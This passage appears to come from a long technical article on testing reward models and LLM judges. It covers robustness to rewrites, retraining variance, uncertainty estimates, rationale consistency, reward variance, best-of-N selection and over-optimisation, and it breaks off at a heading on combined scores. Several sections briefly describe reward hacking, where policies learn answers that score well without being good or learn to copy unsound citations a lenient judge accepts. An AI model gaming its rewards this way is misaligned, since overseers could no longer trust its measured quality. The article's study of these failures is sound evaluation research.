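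A sound model can fail the test if a rewrite changes more than the wording. Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. A paraphrase could remove the subtle error that made one answer worse, and deleting a random word could remove a "not". Other changes test a separate skill, such as decoding a question in which each letter has been shifted 13 places. A model that can't decode it will fail however well it judges ordinary text.

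An unsound model can pass if the rewrites don't change the cue it relies on. For example, a model that always scores the longer answer higher will keep the same ranking after most typos and punctuation changes.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer *y* with a paraphrase *ỹ* and a training score *s*, they minimised

(*r(x, y)* − *s*)² + α(*r(x, y)* − *r(x, ỹ)*)²,

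with α usually set to 10. On the Chat Hard items, the average drop shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But about half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original items, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the rewritten items rose only from 54.1% to 57.7%. On safety items the drop also shrank, although accuracy was lower on both the original and the rewritten versions. A developer comparing two models should therefore look at accuracy on the rewritten items as well as the drop. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same benchmark to compare three training methods on models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

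### Comparing rewrites with exact repeats

Rankings don't show how far a score moves. For judges that give scores, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, compare the effect of rewriting an answer with the noise between repeated calls:

ratio = σ²_rewrite / σ²_repeat.

The numerator is the variance of the scores across rewrites of one answer, and the denominator is the variance across exact repeats.

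The test used 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people. The team made 55 rewrites of each plan that kept the same itinerary but, for example, discussed the travellers in a different order. Three LLM judges scored the rewrites at temperature 0 and also scored each unchanged plan five times. For medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, the score variance was 1.10 across rewrites and 0.42 across repeated scorings of the unchanged plans, a ratio of about 2.6.

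The rewrites' scores also contain ordinary noise, so the ratio would be about 1 if wording had no effect. If the judges scored each rewrite once, wording added about 1.10 − 0.42 = 0.68, or 1.6 times the noise.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is sensitive to wording, because the ratio also rises when the judge's scores have little noise. On medium-quality plans for eight people, Qwen3.5-Plus's scores had a variance of 0.46 when the wording changed and 0.25 when nothing changed, a ratio of about 1.9. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's variances were 1.32 and 1.31, a ratio of 1.0, even though its scores varied much more than Qwen's when the wording changed.

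The ratio is uninformative when repeated scores are identical, as they always are for a scalar reward model. In the study, Gemini 3 Flash's ratio was infinite whether its variance across rewrites was 0.12 or 1.72.

For a scalar model, a tester can instead compare the effect of wording with the differences between answers. Zheng, Yang and colleagues define a signal-to-noise ratio for this as the variance in true quality among answers to one prompt, divided by the variance of the judge's errors. Suppose a group has eight answers, the errors are independent and normally distributed, and one answer is a standard deviation better than average. The judge will score that answer above the group's average 86% of the time if the two variances are equal, and 98% of the time if the variance in quality is four times the error variance.

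The choice of answers also affects this check. Low-quality plans scored near the bottom of the scale, which left their scores little room to change. For eight people, the variance of these scores across rewrites was only 0.25, so testing a judge only on poor answers would make it look stable.

### Retraining with another random seed

Training a reward model involves random choices, such as the starting values of its new weights and the order of the examples. These choices may change which answers the model ranks highest.

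In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 model at each of three sizes, using a different seed for each copy. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Accuracy varied little within each group of 25, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. This held at every size, for both summaries and chatbot answers.

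Two models can disagree that much even when their accuracy is similar. The bound for repeated calls applies here too, so two models that are each 70% accurate can disagree on up to 60% of pairs.

Two good reward models may choose different answers when several of the 16 are about equally good, so a different choice doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unsound. The scores that other models give the chosen answer are more informative. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models from other pretraining runs scored it significantly lower than the model that chose it did. Models from the same pretraining run gave scores closer to the chooser's and also overrated the answer. A developer who changes only the fine-tuning seed will therefore underestimate the variation, and should also try a different base model.

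Comparing raw scores can exaggerate how much retrained reward models disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. But Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so each model can add its own constant to all of those scores. The spread of scores for one answer may therefore come from these constants, from real disagreement, or from both.

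Retraining also can't reveal an error that comes from the training data or from a tendency that all the models share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained chatbots against their reward models, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% for three of the five models. Combining all five models didn't prevent the increase.

### Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

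Several versions of a reward model can also show which individual verdicts to distrust. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four ways to do this. Two use ensembles, or groups, of reward models or of small scoring layers on a shared model. A third randomly switches off parts of one model on each pass, and the fourth uses a Bayesian estimate of the final layer's weights.

Each method assigns each answer an average reward *r* and an uncertainty *u*, which form an interval from *r* − β*u* to *r* + β*u*. In an ensemble, *u* is the standard deviation of the members' rewards. A verdict counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Suppose three members give one answer 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, and the other 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. With β at 1, the intervals run from 2.0 to 2.4 and from 1.0 to 1.8, so the verdict is confident. With β at 2, the intervals overlap, so the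 verdict is not confident.

The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. Both rates are necessary, because a model that is never confident has a confident-false rate of zero. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident on 60 of those and on five of the other 20. Its confident verdicts are right 92% of the time, and the rest are right only 57% of the time. A developer could send the 35 uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, as the title of *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) suggests.

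No method was best in every setting. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the underlying model fixed did much better when it had already been trained to score answers. Gains from size tapered off, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

Unwanted constants can also make a sound ensemble look uncertain. Suppose three members score the same two answers 5 and 4, 1 and 0, and −3 and −4. All three prefer the first by one point, but each answer's rewards have a standard deviation of 4, so the two answers' intervals overlap. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem with a training penalty that keeps each pair's rewards centred on zero.

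False confidence is harder to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles can underestimate uncertainty on answers far from the training data because their members may all make the same error there. *RewardUQ* evaluated its methods on RewardBench but did not use them to train a policy, so its results don't show whether the uncertainty estimates are reliable on such answers.

### Comparing stated reasons with human reasons

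A generative reward model can reach the right verdict for a poor reason. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure this with rationale consistency, the share of people's reasons that the model also gives.

They started with 250 answer pairs from each of four areas of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons, and the team kept the items with three to seven. The model under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model scores how well each of the model's reasons matches each human one, from 0 to 1. Each reason can be matched only once, so one broad statement can't earn credit for several human reasons. If *S*ₖ is the highest total score possible under this rule for item *k*, and *H*ₖ is the number of human reasons, then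 over *N* items

rationale consistency = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ₖ/*H*ₖ.

In one example, the task was to write advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. People preferred answer B and gave four reasons, including that answer A left out the game's name and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 gave three of the four human reasons and scored 75%. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length, and scored 0%.

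Among the 19 models tested, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but had much lower rationale consistency. The best models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. Wang and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and rationale consistency "deceptive alignment". That term usually implies that a model is hiding its aims, but their results show only that correct verdicts can come with poor reasons.

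The team also used the measure in training. The reward was zero for a wrong verdict, and for a correct one it was the average precision of the reasons, which is higher when the reasons that match human ones come early in the list. With four human reasons and matches in first and third place, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. With matches in fourth and fifth place, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16.

| | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
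|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 items (0.25 before training) | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing (0.24 before training) | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the model's verdicts then contradicted them. With both rewards, the model improved a lot on the kind of data it was trained on, but hardly at all on creative writing. The gain in accuracy may also come partly from extra training information, since several human reasons contain more information than a single verdict.

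A good judge can score low on this measure. It gets no credit for a valid reason that people left out, and if it gives five reasons, it can match at most five of the seven that people gave. A score of 0.4 is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a second person would give the same reasons as the first.

A poor judge can score high, because its stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. It could learn to write reasons that people often give, and its other reasons could be false without lowering the score. A more direct test would correct the flaw the judge named and check whether the verdict changes.

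Using a language model to match the reasons adds another source of error. Wang and colleagues replaced the original grader, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (*R*² = 0.983). The results therefore probably don't depend on the quirks of one grader, but both graders could accept the same vague matches. People would need to match a sample of the reasons to rule this out. The team checked 93 items by hand, but that check covered how GPT-5 had split the explanations. GPT-5 was also one of the 19 models tested, and its way of phrasing reasons may have made its answers easier to match.

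### The quality of the top-ranked answers

Accuracy gives every pair equal weight, but a developer who uses a reward model to select answers cares most about the ones it ranks highest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, measure the quality of those answers directly. Their metric, RETA, takes the share η of answers that the reward model scores highest for each prompt:

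RETA(η) = average quality of the top share η / average quality of all the answers,

averaged over prompts. A score of 1 is what random selection would give. Suppose eight answers have qualities of 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2, which average 5. If a reward model's top two have qualities of 7 and 5, RETA(1/4) is 6/5 = 1.2. A perfect model would get 7.5/5 = 1.5.

The main test used 100 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful dataset and 256 answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4 scored the answers' quality from 1 to 10. Labelling cost $199, and testing another reward model on the same answers needs no new labels.

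| Reward model | Accuracy on the Helpful test set | RETA(1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 1.063 |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.7% | 1.061 |
| Ziya-7B | 65.7% | 1.039 |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 1.036 |
| Perfect selection | 100% | 1.184 |

RAFT-3B had the highest accuracy of the ten reward models but the second-lowest RETA. It achieved 20% of the possible improvement over random selection, compared with 34% for Starling-7B. Chen and colleagues suspect that RAFT-3B had seen test data during training. Its accuracy on pairs of Llama 2's answers was only 42.8%, so measuring accuracy on the policy's answers would also have revealed the problem. However, this low accuracy is hard to reconcile with a RETA above 1, because a model that ranked pairs worse than chance would rarely pick a top quarter of answers that was better than average.

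Chen and colleagues average over many top answers because a single choice is too noisy. By one ranking measure, one of their reward models placed seventh out of ten when judged by its first choices but second when judged by its second choices. But averaging the top quarter can hide a failure at the very top, and best-of-16 sampling uses only about the top sixteenth. The quality of the answers that Deberta-0.3B and Ziya-7B selected began to fall as η, the fraction of answers averaged, approached zero. A developer should therefore set η close to 1/*N* for best-of-*N* sampling and use more prompts to offset the extra noise.

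A sound reward model can have a RETA close to 1 if the policy's answers are all about equally good, so RETA should be reported with the perfect-selection figure. RETA also depends on the grader's scale. If the grader in the eight-answer example had scored from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, every quality score would be one point lower and RETA would rise from 1.2 to 1.25, with no change in the selection.

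A reward model can also do well by sharing the grader's biases. Starling-7B was trained on AI feedback, and GPT-4 graded the answers, so this may explain some of its lead. Starling-7B was also built from Llama 2 7B Chat, which wrote the answers, and it may do less well when another model writes them.

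## What happens when an accurate reward model is used for training or selection

Accuracy does not measure how far apart a reward model's scores are or which answers it gets wrong, but both affect the outcome when a developer trains a policy against the model.

### How rewards change a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts with a policy already trained to imitate good answers. The policy generates two or more answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

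Most developers also penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point, so training maximises the average over prompts of

E[*r(x, y)*] − λ KL(π, π₀),

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy before this training began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' answer probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The size of each update depends on the gaps between scores. The RLOO algorithm weights each answer by its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. If two answers score 0.51 and 0.50, their weights are +0.01 and −0.01. If they score 1 and 0, the weights are +1 and −1, a hundred times larger.

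### Reward variance and judge variance

Reward variance measures these gaps. For a prompt *x*, it is the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to the policy's answers:

Var[*r(x, y)*] = ½ E[(*r(x, y)* − *r(x, y′)*)²],

where *y* and *y′* are two answers drawn independently from the policy.

Judge variance is noise in repeated verdicts on the same answer, whereas reward variance is the spread of rewards across different answers, which training needs. A scalar reward model has almost no judge variance, but its reward variance can be large or small. When a noisy LLM judge supplies the rewards, that noise adds to the measured reward variance, so a wide spread of rewards helps training only if it reflects real differences between answers.

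Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two answers. One reward model scores the better answer 0.51 and the worse one 0.50, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both models are 100% accurate, but the first has a reward variance of 0.000025 and the second has 0.25, which is 10,000 times larger.

### A lower bound on training time

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that low reward variance makes training slow however accurate the reward model is. If *V* is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the policy's average reward by a fixed amount is at least

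*C* × *V*^(−1/3).

The constant *C* depends on the size of the increase, the penalty, the maximum answer length and the policy's architecture. The bound applies to both the reward model's scores and the true quality of the answers. In the two-answer example, the bound is higher for the first reward model by a factor of about 21.5, the cube root of 10,000.

The gradient of the training objective determines how fast the policy improves, and low reward variance makes that gradient small. This alone wouldn't prove that training is slow, since the gradient might grow after a few steps. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient also changes slowly when reward variance is low, so it stays small for a long time.

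The bound is a minimum and not a forecast. *C* shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length, so for long answers the guaranteed time is tiny. In the two-answer example, the true ratio is easy to work out for a policy that has one adjustable number per answer and no penalty. With a single training prompt and very small steps, the probability *p* of the better answer grows at the rate

2*p*²(1 − *p*)² × (gap between the two rewards).

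Training therefore takes exactly 100 times as long when the gap is 100 times smaller. The paper proves a separate bound for such simple policies, which grows as *V*^(−1/2) and gives the same factor of 100.

Razin and colleagues also show that a very inaccurate reward model can train a policy quickly. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers, and a reward model gives one excellent answer a reward of 1 and the other 99 answers rewards close to zero, in reverse order of quality. It ranks at most 99 of the 4,950 pairs of answers correctly, an accuracy of at most 2%. Training still raises the true reward quickly, as long as the policy already writes the excellent answer reasonably often. The example proves that accuracy alone can't establish how fast a policy will improve, though no real reward model looks like this. The researchers stress that accuracy remains desirable.

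### Why rescaling the rewards may not help

Multiplying every reward by *c* multiplies the reward variance by *c*². A factor of 100 would turn rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 into 50 and 51. With no penalty, both reward models in the example would then train the policy at the same speed.

In practice the algorithm samples only a few answers per prompt, so each update is noisy, and rescaling magnifies both this noise and the reward model's errors along with the signal. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling didn't change the pattern of results, although they leave open whether more sophisticated methods or more answers per prompt would help.

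A single constant also can't fix a reward model that separates answers well on some prompts and hardly at all on others. In the paper's experiments, the team had already put all the reward models on one scale by scoring ten answers to each of 500 prompts with each model, subtracting the average of the 5,000 scores and dividing by their standard deviation. The average reward variance is then roughly the share of the total spread that lies between answers to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts and can't help the policy choose a better answer.

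The standard form of GRPO, another common algorithm, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 then have the same effect as scores of 0 and 1. This solves the problem in the example, but it also gives a meaningless gap the same weight as a real one.

### Testing the theory on a small policy

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. Because human labels are expensive, they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The five differed in how many of the training prompts had answers from the policy itself rather than from the public UltraFeedback dataset.

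A sixth reward model used the true reward but shrank it 1,000-fold on half of the training prompts. The shrinking left the order of the answers unchanged, so this model was perfectly accurate, but it gave the policy almost no signal on those prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Rank by true gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
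| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), training with the perfectly accurate reward model had raised the true reward less than training with four of the five inaccurate ones. The paper plots the gains without listing them, but the ranks in the last column are the only order that fits its rank correlations for these six models.

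Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on the UltraFeedback answers. An average of accuracy and reward variance had the highest correlation, 0.94, as one would expect if training needs both.

With only six reward models, the 95% interval around 0.83 would run from about 0.07 to 0.98 if they were a random sample. The five trained models also rank the same by reward variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so it is unclear from them which of the two mattered. The evidence that variance matters separately comes mainly from the sixth model, to which the team deliberately added a defect. The results were similar when the team changed the number of affected prompts or the amount of shrinking.

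The model in the 0% row had the highest accuracy of the five trained models on the UltraFeedback answers, but the lowest on the policy's own answers, and it produced the smallest gain. A developer choosing by accuracy on a standard benchmark, where the answers come from other models, would have picked this model.

The team also trained the policy directly on the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. For the first couple of epochs, training on an inaccurate reward model with more variance could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The inaccurate models lost this advantage with longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner under them and could fall, because the policy learned to write answers that scored well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking. The accurate reward models also moved the policy less far from its starting point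 to reach a given level of quality.

These results come from short training runs of six epochs, on policies of up to about three billion parameters, with a reward model used in place of human judgment. They don't establish how much reward variance a much larger policy needs.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on how likely the policy is to produce each answer. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers. Reward model A gives the first answer a reward of 1 and everything else −1, and reward model B does the same for the second. If a policy produces the first answer 20% of the time and the second once in a million tries, its reward variance is 0.64 under A and 0.000004 under B. For a policy with those probabilities swapped, the variances swap too. Razin and colleagues prove that in cases like this, training can be arbitrarily slower with B than with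 A for the first policy, and arbitrarily slower with A than with B for the second, even if both policies start with the same average quality.

They also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised true reward the most varied by policy, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned. Because it was inaccurate, it didn't produce the largest gains in true reward.

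Malik and colleagues found that some reward models that topped RewardBench 2 failed to improve policies built from a different starting model than the reward model. A mismatch between reward model and policy may also explain this result.

### Choosing the best of N answers

In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters. A reward model that scores two answers 0.51 and 0.50 selects the same one as a model that scores them 1 and 0. A perfectly accurate reward model always ranks the best available answer first, so no other reward model can do better, as Razin and colleagues also prove.

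The average accuracy of a reward model or judge does not show which kinds of pairs it gets wrong. Suppose a judge is right on all 80 test pairs in which one answer is clearly better and guesses on the 20 close ones, for an accuracy of 90%. If one policy writes all the answers, most pairs may be close, and the judge's choices will then be little better than chance.

Correlation is even easier to misread. Developers often check pointwise scores by correlating them with reference scores over all prompts and answers together. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The answers came from two Llama models, one with two different system prompts. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Only the second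 figure measures how well the judge distinguishes between answers to the same prompt.

Most of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Given these figures, agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06. If the judge had given all four answers to a prompt the average of its actual scores for them, the overall correlation would have been about 0.48, even though the scores would have been no help in choosing an answer.

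Landesberg measures the practical value of a judge by recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice),

with each quality averaged over prompts. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice is worth 0.7425 on average. A judge that gives all four the same score has a recovery of zero, and one that picks the second-best answer has a recovery of −27%, worse than choosing at random.

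GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice among four answers. Ties were one reason these figures were low. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. When its scores differed, it agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. Breaking ties at random lowers the agreement across all pairs to about 55%.

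Asking GPT-5 to compare answers directly restored much of the information lost when it scored them separately. On 7,000 pairs of answers, the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, the pairwise verdict was right 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could often tell answers apart even when it had given them the same score.

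The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which raises both recovery figures. Choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing among four, and the gains from pairwise judging did not appear in every best-of-four test. Pairwise judging also brings back the risk of position bias.

### Tied rewards in training

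If every sampled answer to a prompt gets the same reward, the reward variance is zero and the policy learns nothing about which answer was better, even if the rewards are rescaled.

Ties are common when an LLM judge marks answers against a rubric, or checklist of criteria. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study judges that mark each criterion as true or false. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. With five equally weighted criteria, only six rewards are possible. GRPO compared eight answers per question in this study, so at least two would tie under such a rubric.

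The reward tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that have equal rewards, averaged over groups. If six of a group's eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 54%. The group uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal. The example group doesn't count towards it, because two of its rewards differ from the rest.

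The study compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion. Ratings lowered the reward tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Policies trained with ratings on medical and scientific questions scored higher than those trained with verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, they scored higher in seven of eight, even though that judge's measured accuracy was lower with ratings in every setting.

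This result suggests that finer rewards can make up for lower accuracy, but the evidence is limited. A method with no advantage would win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons about 23% of the time, and several of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The two accuracy figures also measure different things. A true-or-false verdict is scored as right or wrong, while a rating loses a tenth of a point for each step between it and the average rating of three stronger models.

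Another part of the study shows that more ties don't always make the trained policy noticeably worse. On medical questions for the policy Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B had a tie rate of 69.4% when it gave only verdicts and 34.8% when it wrote a critique first. All eight rewards were equal in 38.8% of the groups without critiques and 6.2% of the groups with them. Yet the trained policies scored almost the same on both medical tests (0.262 against 0.261, and 0.323 against 0.321). A high tie rate is a reason to look more closely at a judge, but it does not predict the result of training by itself.

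The same study used judges to select answers to 400 questions. Across two policies, two judges and two subjects, the selected answer was always better on average than a single answer from the policy. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with four answers to choose from to 17.2 with 40. These conditions favoured the judges, which were given the same rubric as the final grader, whereas a judge choosing an answer for a real user rarely has a rubric.

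### Over-optimisation

A large N or a long training run exploits a reward model's errors more. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's scores, whether or not true quality improves. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the scores keep rising but true quality stalls or falls. Researchers study it without constant human labelling by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and training smaller reward models on its preferences. Leo Gao and colleagues introduced this method.

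Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* to test how well accuracy predicts the final policy. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine, which made 90 combinations. For each one, they improved the same Llama model by best-of-N sampling or by PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and calculated

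(gold score after using the tested model − starting gold score) / (gold score after using the gold model − starting gold score).

If the gold score starts at 1.0 and reaches 3.0 with the gold model but 2.2 with the tested one, the result is 0.6. Although the paper calls this measure a drop ratio and uses it to estimate "regret", higher values are better. A positive correlation with accuracy therefore means that accuracy helps.

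The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's rank correlations were 0.66 and 0.47, which means that, ignoring ties, the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83% of the time in best-of-N and 73% in PPO. Accuracy is therefore useful for ruling out poor reward models, but Wen and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

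The two methods differ partly in how far they move the policy. Best-of-N moves it by a KL divergence of log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is only 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. PPO has no such limit in this study because the KL penalty is zero.

To explain why equal accuracy can lead to different outcomes, it helps to start with a case in which it wouldn't. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both have normal distributions with an average of zero. Let *d* be the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the score. An answer that scores *s* then has an average true reward of *d* × *s*. Wen and colleagues work out the relation between accuracy and *d* numerically, but it also has a simple form:

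*d* = sin²[π(accuracy − ½)].

An accuracy of 75% gives a *d* of 0.5, so an answer that scores two points above average is really one point better than average. At 85% accuracy *d* is 0.79, and at 95% it is 0.98. Under this model, accuracy alone determines how much of a higher score is real, and selecting for higher scores never makes the answers worse on average.

The experiments didn't always follow this pattern. As best-of-N selection became stronger, the score from a gold model trained on unaltered labels hardly fell. The score from a gold model trained with 15% of its labels reversed fell noticeably under nearly all the tested models, although their accuracies were similar. So the errors in the second case can't have been independent noise. But a gold model trained on partly reversed labels is an odd substitute for human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens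 in practice.

A reward model with a systematic error can be accurate on its test set and still make a policy worse. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and get worse beyond that, and a reward model scores only length. It would be perfectly accurate on a test set of answers under 300 words. A policy trained against it would improve until its answers reached 300 words, then get worse as they grew longer. Combining several reward models can reduce over-optimisation, but not if they all reward length.

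The choice of test items also affects how well accuracy predicts the outcome. With best-of-N, accuracy on maths questions had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the results on maths questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat had a correlation of only 0.29. With PPO, even the correlation between maths accuracy and maths results was only 0.15. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the overall correlations slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

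Wen and colleagues also found that testing reward models on the policy's own answers didn't consistently improve the predictions. That seems to conflict with the Pythia experiment, where the reward model with the lowest accuracy on the policy's answers produced the smallest gain. The difference probably comes from how the reward models were made. Wen and colleagues randomly reversed training labels, which damages a model's judgment of all kinds of answers, so the damage shows up on almost any test set. The Pythia reward models were trained on different kinds of answers, so some were weak specifically on the policy's own.

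### Errors that lean in one direction

An LLM judge that supplies rewards can accept bad answers or reject good ones. A single accuracy score combines these two errors, although they have different effects on which behaviour gets rewarded.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*. Eight judges checked 624 citations in a long report on 25 topics. Many of the report's claims contained deliberate errors. For each citation, the judges decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Six language models proposed the gold labels, and a human reviewer checked every label and settled the disagreements.

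Only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. The paper compares judges by F1, a measure that ignores correctly rejected citations:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of sound citations accepted, *FP* the number of unsound ones accepted and *FN* the number of sound ones rejected. The counts in the table follow from the reported F1 scores and rejection rates.

| Factual support | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
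|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Kappa | 0.580 | 0.590 |
| Sound citations rejected | 21 of 115 (18%) | 54 of 115 (47%) |
| Unsound citations accepted | 71 of 509 (14%) | 12 of 509 (2%) |

The two judges score almost the same on F1 and kappa. If GPT-OSS-120B were used to give rewards, it would give none for nearly half of all sound citations, and Leung and colleagues argue that a policy trained with such a strict judge might learn to cite less or to hedge its claims. GPT-5.4-mini would reward one in seven unsound citations, and a policy might learn to produce the kinds of unsound citations it accepts.

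Neither judge is clearly the better choice. On average, a sound citation earns 0.68 more than an unsound one from GPT-5.4-mini (0.82 − 0.14) and 0.51 more from GPT-OSS-120B (0.53 − 0.02). GPT-5.4-mini, the more lenient judge, would give the stronger training signal if the errors were random, but its signal will weaken during training if the citations it wrongly accepts share a feature that the policy can learn to copy. Across all eight judges, the subtlest changes, such as crediting a discovery to the wrong person, were rejected about 86% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for claims that reversed the truth.

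All eight judges were too strict on source relevance. They passed between 42.9% and 72.0% of the citations, while 79.3% were relevant according to the gold labels. This may be partly due to the prompt, whose criteria included whether the source supported the claim as well as whether it covered the same topic. A policy trained on scores for both relevance and factual accuracy could then lose reward twice for one factual error. A developer could fix this by rewriting the relevance prompt, without changing the judge.

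Leung and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these judges, so the effects on training are predictions. They also used a single report with an unusually high share of false claims. For a policy that mostly cites its sources correctly, wrong rejections would make up a larger share of the errors. If 80% of its citations were sound, GPT-OSS-120B would wrongly reject about 38 of every 100 citations and wrongly accept fewer than one, while GPT-5.4-mini would wrongly reject about 15 and wrongly accept about three.

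## Combining the checks into a test before use

A developer who has run several checks on a judge can decide whether to use it by combining the results into a single score with one pass mark, or by setting a separate requirement for each check. A single score is easier to report and rank, but it lets a good result on one check make up for a bad result on another.

### A single score: BabelJudge

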